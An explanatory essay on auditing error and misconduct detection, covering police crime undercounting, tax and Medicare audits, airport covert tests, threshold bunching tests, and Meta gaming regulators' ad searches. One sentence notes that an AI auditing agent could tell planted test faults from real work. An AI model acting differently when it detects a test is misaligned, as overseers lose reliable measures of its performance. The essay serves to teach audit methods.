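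Where the sample comes from matters as much as its size. HMIC had concentrated on reports that seemed likely to involve crimes. When inspectors later examined reports of anti-social behaviour aimed at particular people, they found that police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them, according to The Independent. If an officer turns a victim away without writing anything down, no sample of police files will include that victim. An auditor should therefore start from the earliest record available, such as the log of emergency calls.

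Reviewers and the original investigators can disagree for innocent reasons. If the rules are vague, two careful people will sometimes decide the same case differently, so two reviewers should check some cases to find out how often that happens. Reviewers may also vindicate the investigators. *Unfounding Sexual Assault*, a study of reports made to the Los Angeles police in 2008, concluded that the department had used the label "unfounded" properly in most cases.

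An organisation can defeat the procedure by choosing the sample itself or tidying the files first, so the auditor should draw the sample only after the organisation has handed over a fixed copy of its records. To measure improvement, the auditor should repeat the same procedure later. HMICFRS's report *Hertfordshire Constabulary* did this by comparing random samples from autumn 2023 with others from December 2024 and January 2025.

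### Independent yardsticks

An auditor can also check a figure against one that the organisation does not control. For example, the New York comptroller compared the gunshot detection contract's score with what police officers found at the scene.

Random tax audits provide a baseline for judging the audits an agency chooses. In the tests by Henderson and colleagues, 47% of random audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, so a tax office with a 47% hit rate by that measure would be selecting no better than at random. But random audits find only what the examiners can recognise. John Guyton and colleagues estimated in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021) that the richest 1% of Americans fail to report about 21% of their income, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that random audits miss.

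Medicare has a similar check. Each year CMS draws a random sample of claims, asks the doctors and hospitals for the medical records, and estimates the share of spending that broke the rules. For 2024 the estimate was 7.66%, or about $31.7 billion. It is a good measure for the programme as a whole, because claims enter the sample whether or not anyone suspected them, but it is too coarse to test a single detection system. The Fraud Prevention System's adjusted savings in 2014, for example, were $133 million, less than 0.5% of the 2024 total. The estimate also counts missing paperwork as an error and may miss fraud supported by a complete set of forged records.

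For crime, the second source is usually a survey that asks people whether they have been victims. The American version interviews about 240,000 people a year. To compare it with police records, an auditor keeps only the crimes that victims say they reported to the police, and sorts them by the date of the crime instead of the date of the interview. If reported crime holds steady in the survey but falls in the police figures, the police may have stopped recording some of it.

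A gap can have many other causes. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) discusses an extreme case, in which violent crime fell by 2% between 2021 and 2022 in the police figures but rose by 75% in the survey. This was partly because people interviewed in early 2022 described crimes from late 2021. The survey also leaves out children under 12, homeless people and businesses. In 2020, even after adjustment, the survey showed a lower rate of serious violence than the police figures (2.4 per 1,000 people against 3.8), which undercounting by police cannot explain.

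The survey is also imprecise. Its rate of serious violence reported to police in 2023 was 3.8 per 1,000, but the true value could be from 2.9 to 4.7. Police across the country could fail to record a fifth of these crimes, and a single year of survey data would not clearly show it. The national sample is also far too small to check most individual cities. The Presley Center (2026), a criminology research centre in California, notes that criminologists generally treat the survey and police records as complementary.

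A gap between police and survey figures can also open because the police have improved. Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer (2015), in *When Choice of Data Matters*, found that police figures for rape rose during the 1970s and early 1980s while survey figures generally fell. Jensen and Karpos (1993), in *Managing Rape*, had suggested that such gaps might reflect changes in how the police handled cases. If officers were starting to take more victims seriously, the rise in police figures reflected better police work.

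### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded case lets an auditor measure recall without searching for rare errors. Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software reveals whether it was real. If screeners catch 80 of 100 inserted images, their true detection rate for such images is probably between 71% and 87%. An insurer could make a similar estimate from 100 invented claims. Checking unflagged claims would take far longer, because only one in 9,900 was fraudulent in the earlier example.

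The result applies only to threats like the planted ones. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may learn to recognise them, and the test ends before anyone opens a bag. Frequent tests probably also keep screeners alert, which is good for security but makes the measured recall higher than it would be without the tests. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

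Covert tests cover more of the process, because a person carries a mock weapon through the checkpoint. In American tests in 1987, screeners missed 20% of the objects. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the acting head of the screening agency lost the job. That sample is large enough to rule out bad luck, but the testers knew how the system worked. Their 96% success rate measures how often an informed attacker would get through, and is weak evidence of how often screeners would miss a pocketknife that an ordinary passenger had forgotten about.

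The simplest way to defeat a covert test is to learn about it in advance. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded in 2006 that staff at San Francisco's airport had tracked covert testers on security cameras and warned the screeners. Testing AI auditing agents with planted faults has a similar weakness if the agent can tell a test from real work. An auditor running either kind of test should use new cases each time, tell as few people as possible, and check that the cases look ordinary to someone who doesn't know about the test.

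### Bunching at deadlines and thresholds

When a case counts differently on either side of a line, people may push it across. An auditor can look for this with nothing more than the dates or scores of all the cases. Justin McCrary's *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008) sets out the standard test. The auditor sorts cases into narrow bands, with no band crossing the threshold, and fits a smooth line to the number of cases in each band, separately on each side. Both lines then give an estimate of how many cases there should be right at the threshold, and the test statistic is

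*θ* = ln(estimate from above) − ln(estimate from below).

If nobody has moved cases across the threshold, *θ* should be close to zero.

Suppose an insurer investigates every claim that scores 50 or more, and claims handlers type in some of the answers that determine the score. An auditor finds 200 claims with a score of 49 and 120 with a score of 50. A rough version of the test gives *θ* = ln(120/200) = −0.51, with a standard error of √(1/120 + 1/200) = 0.12. The gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. McCrary's fitted lines distinguish a sudden drop like this from a gradual decline in claims as scores rise.

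Innocent explanations include rounding, which piles up cases at convenient numbers, and another rule that uses the same threshold. The test can also miss manipulation completely if people move cases in both directions, because the movements cancel out.

Month-end closures can have the same problem. Suppose a detective unit closes ten cases every working day, of which four on average would normally be solved. Its manager checks the share solved each month. An auditor adds up a year of closures, with 21 working days in each month.

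| Working days of the month | Solved | Unsolved | All closures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 54 | 306 | 360 | 15% |
| Middle fifteen | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 | 40% |
| Last three | 234 | 126 | 360 | 65% |
| Whole month | 1,008 | 1,512 | 2,520 | 40% |

The number of closures per day is perfectly even, so a chart of it would show nothing unusual. But the last three days should contain about a seventh of the solved cases, or 144, and chance would seldom move that figure by more than 22. The actual figure is 90 higher than expected. The detectives seem to be closing solved cases early to count them in the current month and holding unsolved ones over to the next.

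The detectives gain almost nothing from this practice. In the first month, the share of solved cases rises from 40% to about 44%. After that, an equal loss at the beginning of each month cancels the gain at the end, and the share returns to 40%. If the detectives stopped, they would have one bad month at about 36%, which may be enough to deter them from stopping.

Before accusing anyone, the auditor should check whether prosecutors approve charges at a meeting near the end of each month. It would also help to compare the unit with one that has no monthly target, and to see whether the pattern moves when the reporting date does. The best evidence is in the case files. If detectives finished work on an unsolved case on the 20th but didn't close it until the 2nd of the next month, someone should be able to explain the delay. A unit could hide the pattern by entering false closing dates, so the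 auditor also needs to know when the computer saved each entry.

Bunching does not prove that a target does harm. English emergency departments discharged or admitted an unusually large number of patients just before the four-hour limit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used that bunching to study the target's effects. They found that the target distorted some medical decisions but estimated that it also cut deaths among the affected patients by about 14%.

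### Unusual ratios

When two figures normally move together, a large mismatch between them can reveal a problem. In the 1990s, police in St. Paul, Minnesota, claimed to solve 90% to 100% of rapes while making arrests at a rate far below the national average. Women's eNews' *City, National Rape Statistics Highly Suspect* (2001) reports that the FBI, which collected both figures, never questioned them. Dividing one figure by the other would have been enough to flag the discrepancy, which was probably due to exceptional clearance.

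In *How to Lie with Rape Statistics*, the law professor Corey Rayburn Yung (2014) looked for police departments that left rapes out of their reports to the FBI. The study covers 1995 to 2012 and includes 210 departments that each served at least 100,000 people. Yung used murder counts as the benchmark because they can be checked against death records, and rape counts have no comparable outside check.

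For each city and year, Yung expressed the rape rate and the murder rate as percentages of the national rates and subtracted the murder percentage from the rape percentage. A city with an average rape rate and six times the average murder rate would score 100 − 600 = −500. Yung then measured each score's distance from the median score in units of the median absolute deviation. This is the median of those distances and, unlike the standard deviation, it hardly changes when a few values are extreme. Yung counted a city's year as suspicious if its score was more than two units below the median, or three in a stricter version.

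Forty-six departments, or 22%, had suspicious figures in at least a third of the years. They included Baltimore, New Orleans, Philadelphia and St. Louis, where journalists had already uncovered undercounting. To estimate the missing rapes, Yung replaced each suspicious rate with

estimated rape rate = (city's murder rate / national murder rate) × national rape rate,

and assumed that undercounting was as common in the rest of the country. The result was between 796,213 and 1,145,309 missing reports over 18 years.

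The list of cities is more convincing than the total. Reviewers later examined police files in some of the listed cities. The Marshall Project's *Overlooking Rape* (2014) describes an inspector general's review in New Orleans, which found that police had investigated only 14% of 1,290 sexual assault cases from 2011 to 2013. But the test's success with the four known cities is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yung designed it around the pattern in their figures.

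The test also flagged all four cities as suspicious in every year after journalists exposed them, including years when their reported rapes had risen sharply. Yung takes this as a sign that some of the manipulation continued. It could equally mean that the test flags honest figures from cities with many murders.

That possibility is serious because the formula assumes that a city with six times the average murder rate should have six times the average rape rate. The two rates rise together, but they could be perfectly correlated even if rape rates rose much more slowly. If such a city's true rape rate were twice the average, the formula's estimate would be three times the true rate. At its peak, New Orleans had 16.9 times the national murder rate. With a national rape rate of about 30 per 100,000 people, the formula would estimate a rate of roughly 500 per 100,000 there. Large-city departments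 may also be a poor guide to small towns.

The victim survey also contradicts Yung's conclusion that rape did not decline. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, reported in 2013 that the rate of rape and sexual assault against women fell by 58% between 1995 and 2010. The National Academies' *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* (2014) concluded that the survey probably undercounts these crimes too. But a survey that misses the same share every year would still show the correct trend, and police departments can't alter its answers.

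Yung considers the estimate conservative because a test for outliers assumes that most departments are honest. If every department left a third of rapes out of its count, none would stand out. A department that undercounts only moderately can also escape detection. An outlier test is therefore best used to decide which departments' files to read first.

### Overturn rates

Appeals give auditors a free second opinion, but only on the decisions that somebody chose to appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 20 claimants appeal and 15 of them win, for an overturn rate of 75%. Even if every appeal decision is correct, the share of all refusals that were wrongful could be anywhere from 1.5%, if every refusal that wasn't appealed was right, to 99.5%, if they were all wrong.

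HHS OIG reported in 2018 that patients and doctors had appealed about 1% of private Medicare plans' refusals between 2014 and 2016, and that the plans had reversed 75% of the refusals that were appealed. For a 2022 report, it had reviewers examine a random sample of 250 refused requests for prior authorisation from one week in June 2019. About 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules. The two reports cover different years and types of refusal, but nobody could have estimated a rate like 13% from the appeals alone.

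Changes in an overturn rate are just as ambiguous. The rate may fall because the insurer is making better decisions, because it settles cases it expects to lose, or because reviewers have become reluctant to disagree with it. The rate may rise because a new appeal form deters all but those with the strongest cases. An auditor should look at the number of appeals alongside the rate, and reopen a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Overturn rates remain useful for comparing decision-makers who handle similar cases. If one examiner loses 60% of appeals and colleagues lose 20%, that examiner's other decisions are worth checking.

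### When the audit becomes the target

Organisations that know how an auditor will check them can improve their results on the check instead of improving their work. In 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025). A month earlier, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* had reported that Meta projected about 10% of its annual revenue would come from advertising for scams and banned goods.

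Japanese regulators checked for scam advertisements by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms. One document called this a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often when looking for scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Eventually, they found none for four days in a row. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

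Meta later used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that each new search triggered another check of the resulting advertisements, which meant a regulator's search could help clean up its own results.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading. He said the company deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

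The deletions made the regulators' searches a bad guide to the scams that remained, although Stone is right that the deletions were real, and users in Japan presumably benefited from them. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual keywords find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes only 5% of the scams, but the regulators' searches then find none. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". That stated aim brings the conduct close to gaming, because a company that only wanted fewer scams would have had no reason to start with the words regulators used.

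Regulators could have made this much harder by drawing a random sample of the advertisements that people actually saw, or by choosing new keywords for every check. They would also have needed to check other countries. When Taiwan required advertisers to prove their identity, Meta's own analysis found that its systems showed some of the blocked advertisements more often elsewhere. An audit of Taiwan alone would have missed this increase and made the requirement look completely successful.

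Audits can also improve behaviour only while they last. Yung studied 31 large American universities whose crime figures had come under federal audit. Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44% during the audits and fell back afterwards, according to The Marshall Project and University of Kansas' *Professor* (2015). Yung concluded that the universities normally undercounted. Publicity from an audit might also encourage students to come forward, but either way, the figures from audited years are a poor guide to other years. Unannounced checks at random times would avoid this temporary change in behaviour.

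### Access, independence and complete logs

All of these methods fail if the auditor cannot see the cases. The police in State College, Pennsylvania, reported 67 rapes between 2013 and 2021 and later admitted that the correct number was 321. They said they had kept using a definition that the FBI replaced in 2013. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), the news organisation that exposed the undercount could not say whether anything else had contributed, because the department refused it access to the investigative files. The police's explanation may be true, and an auditor with access could have tested it in a few days by counting how many of the 254 missing rapes met the old definition.

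An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

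Outsiders can also help by bringing a different point of view. After journalists revealed that Philadelphia's police had buried rape cases, the commissioner invited women's advocates to review the files. Arrests went up, according to Fazlollah, one of the reporters who covered the story.

Finally, the auditor needs a log of everything that entered the system, including what the software dropped before anyone saw it. For each item, the log should contain the score, the software version, the threshold at the time, and every label with its date and the person or program that applied it. Corrections should not overwrite old entries. If the organisation regularly deposits a digital fingerprint of the log with an outsider, it cannot quietly rewrite the log before an audit. The auditor can begin by comparing the number of items that entered the system with the number in the log. If 1,000,000 transactions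 came in and the log accounts for only 80,000, the auditor should first find out what happened to the other 920,000.
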